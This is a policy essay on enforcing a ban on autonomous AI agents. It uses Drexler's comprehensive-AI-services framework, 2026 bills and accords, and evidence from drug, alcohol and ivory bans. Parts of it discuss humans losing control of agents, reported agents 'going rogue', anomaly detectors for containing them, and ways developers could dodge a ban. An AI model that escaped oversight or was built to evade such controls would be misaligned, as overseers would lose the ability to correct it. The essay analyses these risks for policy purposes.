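# Enforcing a global ban on autonomous AI agents: what past bans on profitable goods and technologies show

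## Why would a ban on autonomous AI agents be proposed, and what would it forbid?

A ban on autonomous AI agents would forbid building or running any system that pursues broad goals over long periods and acts in the world with little human direction. A program with a bank account, an internet connection and a standing instruction to make money would clearly be banned. Companies could still sell AI services, which perform bounded tasks on request and pursue no open-ended goals of their own. Examples include a translator, a program that reads X-rays, and a tool that writes and tests a piece of software.

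People who favour a ban on autonomous AI agents worry that humans could lose control of capable agents, and they think society could get most of the benefits of AI without them. But agents may be very profitable. Governments have banned other profitable goods and activities, including alcohol, narcotics, commercial whaling and the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Smuggling, false reporting and bribery followed many of these bans, although some largely held. Judging whether a ban on agents would hold requires first knowing what it would forbid, which is harder to state than it may seem.

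### A world of services

The idea that we could have very capable AI without agents comes mainly from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a 2014 book, had pictured advanced AI as a single, mind-like agent with goals that improves itself until it outstrips its makers. Drexler starts instead from how people actually produce AI. Researchers develop systems that perform tasks as a service to users. He argues that as AI takes over more of the tasks in AI research, progress speeds up across a whole industry of tools, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

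He calls the end point comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The services are "comprehensive" because they include developing new ones. A customer who wants something that no existing system can do can ask for a new system that does it. The collection as a whole then has general ability (the "general" in artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and no single system needs to have it.

Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, a blog essay on Drexler's report, gives the example of a superhuman version of Google Translate. It might handle hundreds of languages and complicated puns, but it would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to get better at translating. Alexander compares this with physical machines, since engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, while evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body.

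Drexler counts agents with stable, bounded abilities among the services. He treats a self-driving car, for example, as an agent because it plans and acts, but it does not learn on its own. The manufacturer pools data from the fleet, trains the next version centrally, tests it and releases it. Drexler considers it unnecessary to build an opaque agent that contains its own development machinery and applies that machinery to goals in the world. He argues that such agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. Much of the economics of a ban depends on this claim.

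Drexler also thinks services are safer. When the development process is separate from the product, developers have many places to intervene. They can restrict the information a system receives, erase what it retains between tasks, compress it into a smaller model, limit its computing power and test its parts one by one. They can also use independently built systems to check each other's work. Drexler adds that optimising a system hard for a bounded task constrains it more tightly, because any resources it spent on something else would count as waste. If this is right, a society that kept the services and banned open-ended agents would lose few benefits and avoid a good deal of danger.

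### What the services make possible

In section 12.10 of the report, Drexler says that even in a world of AI services, somebody will likely build AGI "unless actively prevented". He concedes that systems able to provide any AI function at a superhuman level could presumably build a classic AGI agent too, so services would make it easier to achieve an old ambition that many people still hold. On the same page he writes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

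The two concessions imply that a society that wants to avoid autonomous agents must act to stop them, but will struggle to define what it is stopping. In that passage, Drexler instead hopes that by the time dangerous agents arrive, people will have superhuman services to help contain them. Alexander's examples are anomaly detectors to spot rogue agents, planning systems to find ways to get rid of them, and military research systems to design the weapons. Drexler does not propose a legal ban there, though a reader might argue for one from his premises.

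A ban would pose an odd enforcement problem, because a world of AI services may need to forbid something that its own tools make easier to build. The permitted industry and the forbidden product would share chips, models and skilled staff, and in Drexler's model they would also share an automated development service. He acknowledges that the services could extend to building unaligned AGI agents, whose goals conflict with those of the people they affect. As the legal industry improved, breaking the law would take less effort, but inspectors' detection systems would also improve, and Drexler's model doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

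The more immediate difficulty for anyone drafting a law is that no clear line separates the systems to ban from those to permit. Self-driving cars are easy to permit. At the other extreme, Drexler describes highly adaptive agents that pursue open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers", and says that people who choose to build them present particularly difficult problems. Most commercial AI falls between the two. The same language model can translate a paragraph for one customer and carry out a long project for another, if it runs inside software that lets it use tools and work for hours. A legislator could cap the length of the task, the breadth of the goal, the powers granted to the system or the time between human approvals, but each of these varies by degree, and a developer can design a system to stay just under any cap.

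Some violations might not be deliberate. Drexler warns that services which interact with each other could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. Alexander asks whether training systems in simulated worlds to cope with many kinds of problem might naturally produce agent-like drives without the designers noticing. He also asks whether one can separate thinking from agency indefinitely, since intelligent creatures constantly choose what to look at and which question to take up next. His essay leaves both questions open and offers no evidence either way. They matter to anyone drafting a ban, who must decide whether the offence should depend on what the developer intended or on how the system behaves. A law that required proof of intent would miss accidental agents, while strict liability would put honest service providers at risk of prosecution.

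### The vocabulary of bans

A prohibition regime is the set of laws, agencies and agreements used to forbid a good or activity and try to stop it. Leakage is the forbidden activity that continues anyway. A city can tolerate some illegal bars. People who want to ban agents because they fear a catastrophe may regard even one sufficiently capable agent as too many, so they would have to keep leakage far lower than most earlier bans did.

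People evade a ban when they expect to gain more from evasion than they expect to lose. Their expected loss depends on both the penalty and the detection probability, which is the chance that someone discovers a given violation and traces it to the violator. A hypothetical firm with a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined $50 million faces an expected fine of $5 million. If it cared only about money, it would break the ban for a gain of $8 million.

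The incentive to break a ban depends on how much better the banned product is than the best legal substitute, a permitted product that does much of what the banned one did. A good substitute removes most of that incentive. AI services would be the substitute for agents, and Drexler's view implies that they would be an excellent one. Alexander is less sure. He expects that a system that only gives its plans to a human for review would achieve less than an agent that acts on them, and that this gap would create pressure to build the agent eventually.

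Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a weaker rule, or none, applies to it. A developer might move its servers to a country that never signed the treaty. Moving abroad to avoid rules is a familiar problem in tax and banking. The developer might also stay at home and split one agent into a dozen programs that pass work to each other, each of which looks like a lawful service. Splitting is a bigger problem for this ban than for most, because Drexler's services are designed to be combined.

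Inspectors cannot watch everyone, so governments often enlist gatekeepers. These are private intermediaries, such as banks or cloud providers, that the law requires to check their customers and refuse some of them. Agents that rent computing power or make payments would have to go through these firms. The enforcement burden is the money, intrusion and sanctions that a regime needs to keep leakage below a chosen level.

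### Law and diplomacy in late 2026

As of 21 November 2026, no national law or treaty appears to forbid autonomous agents as a class. Legislators have mostly targeted superintelligence instead. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that seek to ban superintelligence, amid fears that powerful systems could escape human control. Campaigners have drafted treaties with similar aims.

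One of the American proposals bans systems based on their capability rather than their autonomy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It would also forbid systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the wording would cover broad question-answering systems that have no goals, perhaps including much of what Drexler wants to keep, but not an agent of middling ability that ran for months without supervision. The phrase about easy modification does address one difficulty that Drexler raises, because it covers systems that are a short step away from the forbidden ones.

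Under the proposal, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty." A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, in effect acknowledging that developers could otherwise move abroad.

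In early November the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed an ordinance banning technology "vastly outperforming any human" and able to improve itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Councilmember Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, said it is not currently enforceable because experts disagree about where the threshold lies and when AI will reach it. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" and asked how anyone would know. The council had already dropped possible fines for users because Rollo wanted the ordinance to target developers and deployers.

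Rollo also said that a fine of $2,500 a day would make no difference to OpenAI. Over a year that comes to $912,500, which a large company could pay and carry on as before. His aim was for hundreds of cities to adopt the same rule, which might force national lawmakers to take the matter up.

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that President Trump signed an accord on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia and with Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and form board committees to review the auditors' findings. None of these measures limits how autonomous a system may be. Trump called the accord "morally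 binding". The text leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law "over time", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. An earlier version of the story (Associated Press, 2026) noted that many of the executives had called for a slowdown after several incidents in which AI agents had "gone rogue". On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit the technology's development.

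Talks between the United States and China have made a little more progress on a narrow range of issues. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. By 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

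Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If his account is right, this is the closest the two governments have come to a shared limit on autonomy, but it does not cover commercial agents. At the summit of Pacific economies in the same city, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The binding American rules that most directly affect Chinese AI apply to hardware. Three days before the meeting, according to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department had tightened China's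 access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

Even weapons that choose and attack their own targets have no dedicated treaty. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to spend two more years developing a possible accord on them, without committing to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, and Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained that states had settled for talk for the fourteenth year.

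## What does enforcement do to the price and profit of a banned good?

Nobody can yet observe black-market prices for autonomous agents, but economists have studied the prices of illegal drugs for decades, and much of their reasoning applies to any good that people keep selling after a ban. In "Risks and Prices" (1986), Reuter and Mark Kleiman made the first systematic attempt to link enforcement to prices. Caulkins and Reuter restated the theory in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010) and revised it using a quarter-century of data.

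### Enforcement as a tax

When the police seize dealers' drugs, cash or cars, the dealers have to earn the money back from customers. Dealers also risk prison, and injury or death at the hands of other criminals. They demand extra pay for these risks, called risk compensation, much as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places. If sellers compete with each other, the price settles where it just covers all these costs. Enforcement therefore raises the price almost like a tax, except that the government collects nothing.

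If police seize a third of all drug shipments every year, traffickers must ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and users pay for the seized half-kilogram. This adds little to the price if police seize the drugs early in the supply chain. Caulkins and Reuter put the price of a kilogram of cocaine at under $1,500 at export and around $15,000 in Miami, so replacing half a kilogram at the export price costs less than $750.

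Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, wrote the same logic as a formula. In a competitive market, the price P of an illegal good is

P = (c + A)(1 + v) + vF

Here c is what a unit would cost to supply legally, A is what the seller spends per unit to avoid the police, and F is the punishment per unit, expressed in money. The odds of getting caught, v, are the probability of capture divided by the probability of escape. If the chance of capture is one in three, v is one half and (1 + v) is 1.5, the same multiple as in the seizure example.

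Suppose a hypothetical good costs $100 to supply legally. An illegal seller spends another $50 per unit on hiding it, has a one-in-three chance of getting caught, and regards the punishment as equivalent to losing $300 per unit. The seller has to charge $375 to break even. This covers $100 for the good, $50 for hiding it, $75 for replacing what the police confiscate and $150 for the risk of punishment.

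At that price, a seller who escapes makes $225 a unit. A seller who gets caught loses the $150 already spent and suffers a punishment worth another $300. Two sellers escape for every one the police catch, so the gains and losses cancel out and the average seller earns only a normal return. If the legislature doubles the punishment, the price rises to $525 and a seller who escapes makes $375. Becker and colleagues conclude more generally that harsher punishment leaves expected profits unchanged in a competitive market but raises the profits of those who get away. Caulkins and Reuter worry about the example these sellers set for young people with poor prospects in lawful work.

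### What buyers of cocaine paid for

Caulkins and Reuter give this breakdown of the 1990 US retail price of cocaine, from an estimate they first published in 1998.

| Component | Share of total cost (%) |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1 |
| Importing the drug | 12 |
| Retail labour | 13 |
| Higher-level labour | about 3 |
| Seizure of drugs and assets | 8–11 |
| Money-laundering fees | 2–4 |
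| Packaging, processing and inventory | about 2 |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24 |
| Compensation for physical risk | 33 |

Compensation for prison and physical danger made up 57 per cent of the price. Importing made up another 12 per cent, and most of that was also compensation for risk. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smugglers charged about $13,500.

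Illegality also wasted labour. Dealers diluted and packed the drug by hand, because machinery was a poor investment when the police might find it. They kept small stocks and had to watch for robbers as well as police. In Washington in 1988, the typical daily cocaine seller spent 66 hours a month selling $3,600 worth of drugs. These sellers could earn about $7 an hour lawfully, so their time was worth $462, or 13 per cent of sales.

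The figure for physical risk is the largest in the table and probably the least reliable. It comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the cocaine market was near its peak and had attracted many violent young men. Caulkins and Reuter caution that it may not hold for other times and places. The danger also came largely from other people in the trade, and Reuter and Kleiman argued in 1986 that this limits how far police can push prices up. Someone selling illegal software would probably have less to fear from armed rivals, so a ban on agents would have to raise prices almost entirely through legal penalties and the cost of hiding.

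### A lower estimate of the ban's effect

*The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (Miron, 2003) argues that prohibition doesn't explain the whole difference between the price of a raw drug crop and the street price, as many writers had assumed, because legal goods also become far more expensive on their way to the customer. Miron calculated that cocaine in the United States cost 262 times as much as the coca leaf needed to make it, and heroin 844 times as much as the opium. An espresso in Boston cost 126 to 148 times as much as the coffee beans had at the farm, and a beer in a bar cost 556 times as much as the barley. If legal cocaine had the same markup as espresso, the ban would have only about doubled its price.

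Miron also found that street prices were similar to those of legal pharmaceutical cocaine, which American doctors use as an anaesthetic. However, a single company made all the legal bulk cocaine in the United States, and European manufacturers charged 13 to 22 per cent of its price. After removing this monopoly markup, Miron estimated that the street price was about four times the competitive legal price.

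Overall, Miron estimates that prohibition made cocaine 2 to 4 times as expensive as it would be in a legal market, and heroin 6 to 19 times. Earlier research had suggested 10 to 40 times for cocaine and hundreds of times for heroin. The top of Miron's heroin range is shaky. American doctors cannot prescribe heroin, so he started from the price of tiny research samples, scaled it down by a ratio taken from morphine, and then applied cocaine's monopoly markup.

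His explanation for the lower numbers is more robust than the numbers. Illegal sellers pay no taxes, ignore safety and labour law and do not advertise. Miron estimates that such costs account for roughly half the price of legal products, so avoiding them offsets part of the burden of enforcement. Similarly, if the law required providers of AI services to pay for audits, licences and insurance, a firm that secretly sold autonomous agents would avoid those costs, and it would save more as regulators made the rules for lawful services stricter.

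### From the border to the street

Governments often prefer to attack a banned trade near its source, where a few organisations handle large quantities. Whether this raises the price users pay depends on how costs pass down the distribution chain. Caulkins and Reuter use the example of heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the Texas border and $500,000 a kilogram when dealers sell it in tiny amounts in Chicago. Suppose better border policing raises the import price to $75,000.

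In the additive model, heroin is like any other raw material. The wholesaler pays $25,000 more and charges $25,000 more, and so does everyone further down the supply chain. The retail price rises 5 per cent to about $525,000, or slightly more after allowing for drugs lost along the way.

The multiplicative model assumes that a dealer's costs depend mainly on the value of the stock because, for instance, an employee has more reason to steal a more valuable package. A 50 per cent price increase at the border then raises the price by 50 per cent at every later stage, and the retail price reaches $750,000. Policing the border would be ten times as effective as in the additive model.

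Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the multiplicative model very well. But prices were falling at every level then, and another cause, such as the industry's growth, may have pushed them all down together. Caulkins and Reuter consider the question open and suggest that the multiplicative model may describe street sales while the additive model describes wholesale trade.

They are more confident about why most of the markup occurs at the bottom of the chain. A smuggler might want $5 million a year for the risks of the job, and a street dealer only $50,000. If the smuggler moves 500 kilograms a year and the dealer sells half a kilogram, the risk adds $10 to the cost of each gram for the smuggler and $100 for the dealer.

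An illegal developer of AI agents would resemble the smuggler, because one product can serve many customers. A developer who wanted $5 million a year to accept the risk of prison and had 10,000 customers would need to charge each only $500 more a year. Prison terms that would make a street trade very expensive might barely change the price of such a product. Those terms could still work by deterring skilled people from entering the business, a different mechanism from the one in "Risks and Prices".

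### Fewer sales and more revenue

When enforcement raises the price, its effect on the trade depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. Becker and colleagues found that estimates for illegal drugs cluster around −0.5, which means that a one per cent price rise reduces the quantity bought by half a per cent, but the data are poor and the estimates vary widely.

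If the price of the drug doubles and the elasticity stays at −0.5 throughout, the quantity users buy falls to 2 to the power of −0.5, or about 71 per cent of its old level. Spending is price times quantity, so it rises to about 141 per cent of its old level. Economists call demand inelastic when it responds this weakly to price. If the elasticity were −1.5, doubling the price would cut the quantity to about 35 per cent and spending to about 71 per cent.

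In a competitive market, sellers' revenue just covers their costs, including the cost of risk. The additional 41 per cent therefore pays for more smuggling, more concealment and more people willing to face prison. Becker and colleagues call this result paradoxical because stricter enforcement reduces drug use while drawing resources into the drug trade.

Some of the harm from drugs, such as overdoses, falls when consumption falls. Caulkins and Reuter point out that other harms depend on how much money is spent on drugs, including thefts by users who need cash, fights between dealers and the corruption of officials. Mejía, a Colombian economist, argues in a 2014 commentary, *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, that if demand is inelastic, restricting supply raises revenue and gives traffickers more to fight over. In a systematic review, *Effect of Drug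 Law Enforcement* (2015), 13 of the studies covered (87 per cent) found that drug enforcement probably made violence worse. Nine of the 11 that ran regressions on data over time found that violence increased along with enforcement. These are associations, and police may also step up enforcement in places where violence is already growing.

Buyers usually respond more strongly to price when they have time to adjust. A study of opium use in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 that Caulkins and Reuter cite estimated the price elasticity of demand at −0.48 in the short run and −1.38 in the long run. A crackdown that raises prices could therefore increase sellers' revenue at first and reduce it later. Governments can also avoid enriching sellers by making a drug harder to find, since the time users spend searching discourages buying without adding to sellers' revenue.

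For autonomous agents, the elasticity of demand would depend largely on how well AI services could replace them. If services are as good a substitute as Drexler believes, most customers would switch when the price rose, and enforcement would reduce the illegal trade's revenue. If services are much worse, customers would keep buying agents at the higher price.

### Five times the risk at a quarter of the price

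American experience since the 1980s seems to contradict the theory. According to Caulkins and Reuter, a cocaine seller's risk of going to prison was plausibly more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much, after adjusting for purity and inflation. *Prohibition and the Market for Illegal Drugs* (Basov, Jacobson and Miron, 2001) reports that during a somewhat earlier period, 25 years of expanding enforcement, the real prices of cocaine and heroin fell by more than half, while production and consumption stayed roughly flat.

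Caulkins and Reuter answer that the theory describes a stable market, while the cocaine market of the 1980s was still changing. Use was spreading fast, smugglers were opening new routes, and sales were moving from nightclubs to street corners. A growing market can also overwhelm the police, which Kleiman called enforcement swamping. If sales grow tenfold while police resources grow fivefold, the risk per kilogram falls by half, even though arrests are rising. Swamping might explain why prices fell early in the decade, but it cannot explain prices after 1988, when the number of frequent users shrank and the prison population kept growing.

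For that later period, they suggest that demand was weakening and the trade was becoming less violent, so dealers needed less compensation for physical risk. In *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor model how enforcement itself could lower the price. Violent dealers impose costs on their competitors, so when the police remove the violent dealers, the others can operate more cheaply and the price falls.

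Dealers may also be slow to react. An illegal business rarely loses money in the ordinary accounting sense, so a dealer whose profits no longer justify the danger may not notice for years. Dealers tend to give too little weight to distant, uncertain punishment. Mejía adds that enforcement encourages traffickers to innovate. For example, coca farmers spray molasses on their plants to protect them from herbicide, and smugglers have used catapults to throw sacks of drugs over the US-Mexico border.

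Because prices can fall for many reasons, falling prices do not prove that enforcement had no effect. Caulkins and Reuter cite an estimate by Kuziemko and Levitt that cocaine prices would have fallen further without tougher enforcement. But Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed research on arrests, imprisonment and seizures at every level from farm to street. They accept that prohibition itself keeps prices far above those of a legal market, but they found little evidence that increasing the risk to sellers raises prices further, and a modest amount of weak evidence that it does not.

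There were few studies, and nearly all of them dealt with large, established markets. Mejía, commenting on this review, pointed to a deeper weakness: researchers hardly ever find a change in enforcement that is unrelated to the state of the market. If police crack down because a trade is booming, and the boom is making the drug cheaper, tougher policing will coincide with lower prices in the data, whatever effect the policing had.

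Caulkins and Reuter conclude that illegality and a basic level of enforcement produce most of prohibition's effect, and that going further is very expensive. They estimate that in the late 2000s the United States spent about $40 billion a year on drug control, three-quarters of it on enforcement, and had around 500,000 people incarcerated for drug offences. They believe it could have halved the number incarcerated without large adverse effects. Aziani (2026), in a retrospective on Reuter's work, likewise reports that lighter enforcement can achieve many of the intended benefits of prohibition. In another commentary on the 2014 review, Felbab-Brown suggests that enforcement stop aiming to raise prices and instead target the most dangerous traffickers, such as those who are violent, work with terrorists or corrupt the state.

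### Preventing a mass market and shrinking one

The theory of multiple equilibria helps explain why the first enforcement efforts might achieve so much more than later ones. Caulkins and Reuter argue that a drug market can have two equilibria, or states in which it tends to stay: one with few users and high prices, and another with many users and low prices.

A small market tends to stay small because buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, unusual behaviour attracts more disapproval, and a modest police force can put each of the few dealers at serious risk. In a mass market, every user knows several suppliers, and when the police arrest one dealer, the others sell more. Dealers released from prison often return to the trade and replace those newly arrested.

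A tipping point lies between the two states, and a market that passes it grows by itself. In most mathematical models the tipping point is close to the small market, so this growth has already begun once use reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level. A government that waits for a drug to become an obvious problem may therefore have missed the cheapest time to stop it.

Very few countries have shrunk a mass drug market. Caulkins and Reuter's main example is Communist China's suppression of opium in the 1950s, which relied on a degree of coercion that a democracy would not accept. They know of no comparable success by a democratic government. Successful prevention is hard to identify because nobody measures a market that never formed. Policing may have kept drugs such as PCP and GHB from becoming as common as cocaine, but those drugs may also have been less appealing. Methamphetamine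 was popular on the American West Coast well before it reached Missouri, and Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement may have delayed its spread by a decade or more.

Sudden shortages do occur in large markets. In Australia the price of a pure gram of heroin tripled from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001, and overdoses fell by as much as 80 per cent within three months. The price was still $1,500 in 2003. Researchers disagree about whether police operations caused the shortage. A cocaine shortage in the United States lasted about 18 months and raised prices by 50 to 100 per cent at its peak in 1989–90. Governments cannot produce such disruptions on demand, and most end within a year or two as suppliers find new routes and methods.

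If a government is going to ban agents, this reasoning favours doing so early, before many businesses depend on them. However, one constraint on young drug markets might be missing for agents. Drug dealers learn the trade mostly by working with other dealers, so a shortage of experienced suppliers can slow the spread of a new drug. People who wanted to build illegal agents could learn most of what they needed in the lawful AI industry.

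### Taxing instead of banning

Becker and colleagues argue that governments would often do better to legalise a harmful good and tax it heavily. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, removing one unit from the market under a ban raises total spending by the price of that unit. Since sellers' costs equal their revenue, society uses up that much more in smuggling, hiding and punishment. It also loses the benefit to the user, who valued the unit at roughly its price. A gram that sells for $100 must therefore do more than $200 of harm to other people to justify suppressing it, even before counting the cost of the police.

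A tax avoids much of this waste. Buyers still pay a high price and consume less, but the extra money goes to the treasury, and suppliers use fewer resources as sales fall. The hypothetical good described earlier cost $100 to supply legally and sold for $375 under a ban. The government could legalise it and tax it at $274, so lawful firms would sell it for $374. Illegal sellers facing the same police as before would still have to charge $375 and would lose their customers. The state would have to maintain a credible threat against tax evaders, but it would have few people to catch and imprison. Becker and colleagues conclude that the best tax could reduce consumption further than the best-run ban.

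Their proof assumes that legalisation would not greatly increase demand at a given price, though they admit that the evidence on this is unclear. The theory of multiple equilibria gives a reason to doubt the assumption, because legal shops would remove the stigma and the difficulty of finding a seller, which both help keep a small market small.

A tax large enough to match prohibition's effect on price may also create a black market. Miron judges from experience with alcohol and cigarettes that taxes can double or triple a price without creating one. He estimates that a tax of that size would reproduce most of prohibition's effect on the price of cocaine but fall well short for heroin. Becker and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that a government can enforce any tax if it punishes evasion severely enough. That is true in their model, but a real government would have to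 detect and punish evaders as effectively as the model assumes.

Glaeser and Shleifer argued in 2001 that a ban can be easier to enforce than a tax. Anyone who finds a banned good has found evidence of a crime, whereas a tax inspector must also show that the owner has not paid. Becker and colleagues answer that this overlooks the large cost of finding and punishing illegal producers. The advantage Glaeser and Shleifer describe would be smaller for AI agents than for heroin, because a laboratory test can identify heroin, but an inspector who finds a running AI system would still have to establish whether it was a forbidden agent or a permitted service.

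A tax on agents would suit people who think each one does limited harm. It would not satisfy those who fear that a single agent could cause a catastrophe, because anyone who could make enough money from agents to pay the tax could keep using them. Even in Becker and colleagues' model, eliminating a good altogether can be the best policy when it does more harm than its users gain from it and demand is elastic, unless the cost of enforcement rises too steeply as the last sellers become harder to find.

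## How much of a forbidden activity does a ban stop?

Supporters of a ban want to reduce the banned activity, and raising prices is only one way to do that. The reduction is hard to measure because lawbreakers don't report what they do. Researchers have to infer the amount of activity from evidence such as hospital records, carcasses and satellite images. Their estimates of bans' effects range from almost no effect to almost complete success.

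### Drinking under Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. No official sales figures exist for those years, so in 1991 Miron and another economist, Jeffrey Zwiebel, estimated consumption from four things that tend to rise with drinking: deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They calculated how each had moved with recorded consumption when alcohol was legal, and used that relationship to fill in the missing years. The ban seemed to cut consumption by about 70 per cent at first, but by only 30 to 40 per cent within several years.

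Each proxy has weaknesses. Arrests depend on how actively police enforce the law. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after people drink less, because the liver can partly heal, but take years to rise when people drink more. They would therefore reflect the initial drop in drinking quickly and the later rise only after a delay, which makes Prohibition look more effective than it was.

*The Epidemiology of Alcoholic Liver Disease* shows that US death rates from cirrhosis fell steeply around the start of Prohibition and rose after it ended. But part of the fall came before 1920. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used differences between states to separate the possible causes. They found that state bans had little effect, that earlier federal measures against alcohol might explain some of the early decline, and that the constitutional ban itself reduced cirrhosis by about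 10 to 20 per cent.

Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, was more sceptical still, concluding that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggested that drinkers might not have cared much about price, that the ban might have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices might not have risen much, and thought the data gave some support to the last explanation. But *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, cites retail prices collected at the time by the economist Irving Fisher, which rose by more than 700 per cent for beer and 270 per cent for spirits. Fisher campaigned for Prohibition and the Cato Institute campaigns against such laws, so neither is neutral, and price quotations from an illegal trade are patchy.

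The Cato Institute plausibly attributes the difference between beer and spirits to sellers preferring strong, compact drinks because they are easier to hide. A ban on agents might similarly push illegal developers towards systems that run on little hardware.

Some historians defend Prohibition. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that it held down consumption per person long after its repeal. Cirrhosis death rates did not get close to their early-1900s levels until the 1970s, which fits this view, though the Depression and the war also changed how Americans lived. Even by Miron and Zwiebel's estimates, which are fairly favorable to Prohibition, Americans in the later 1920s drank more than half as much as before the ban.

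### A legal sale of ivory

Becker and colleagues argue for legalising and taxing a harmful good on the assumption that lawful sellers would take customers from criminals. The ivory trade is a rare case in which that assumption has been tested. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned international trade in ivory in 1989. Poaching slowed markedly for several years but was climbing again by the mid-1990s. In July 2008 the treaty's standing committee allowed a one-time sale of stockpiled tusks from four southern African countries to go ahead. China bought 62 tonnes and Japan bought 45.

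*Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) used elephant carcasses to measure what poachers did next. Field workers record the dead elephants they find and judge whether poachers killed them. The number killed illegally divided by the total is called the proportion of illegally killed elephants, or PIKE. If the herd grows or the field workers search harder, both numbers should rise in proportion and PIKE should stay the same.

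They used an event study, which looks for a sudden change at the time of an event and assumes that other influences change gradually. Their data covered 77 sites in 38 countries between 2003 and 2013. The average index rose from 0.34 before the announcement to 0.50 afterwards. After allowing for trends, they attributed 0.13 of the increase to an abrupt jump in 2008, which would raise the index from 0.34 to 0.47. A typical site found 13 or 14 elephants a year that had died naturally or been killed lawfully. At such a site, an index of 0.34 corresponds to about 7 poached elephants a year and 0.47 to between 11 and 12, an increase of roughly 66 per cent. Using seizure records, they also estimated that ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by 71 per cent.

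In Hsiang and Sekar's model, each kilogram of legal ivory sold usually displaces less than one kilogram of poached ivory, because the black-market price falls as customers switch to legal ivory, and the lower price attracts other buyers. The share displaced is s/(s + d), where s is the elasticity of supply (how strongly poachers respond to price) and d is the elasticity of demand (how strongly buyers respond), ignoring its minus sign. *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2018) estimates the elasticity of supply at 0.4. If the elasticity of demand were −1, a figure chosen only for illustration, 100 kilograms of legal ivory would displace about 29 kilograms of poached ivory (100 × 0.4/1.4).

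Two other effects work in the opposite direction. A legal trade may remove the stigma of owning ivory or confuse buyers about what is lawful. It also helps smugglers disguise illegal ivory as legal. Chinese law required a photographic identity card for each larger carving. Dealers kept the cards when they sold the carvings, then used them to pass off similar smuggled pieces as legal.

The finding drew heavy criticism. CITES's technical advisers, in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), objected that poaching had been rising since 2006. They said the jump disappears if the analysis gives more weight to sites with more carcasses, and suggested other possible causes, including the financial crisis and cheaper shipping. Do, Levchenko and Ma, in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, found the jump only at small sites, where a single carcass can change the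 index sharply. Seven large sites accounted for more than half of the poached elephants in the data. When they randomly reclassified carcasses at the smallest sites, changing seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008 was enough to make the jump statistically insignificant. They also saw no marked change in ivory prices that year.

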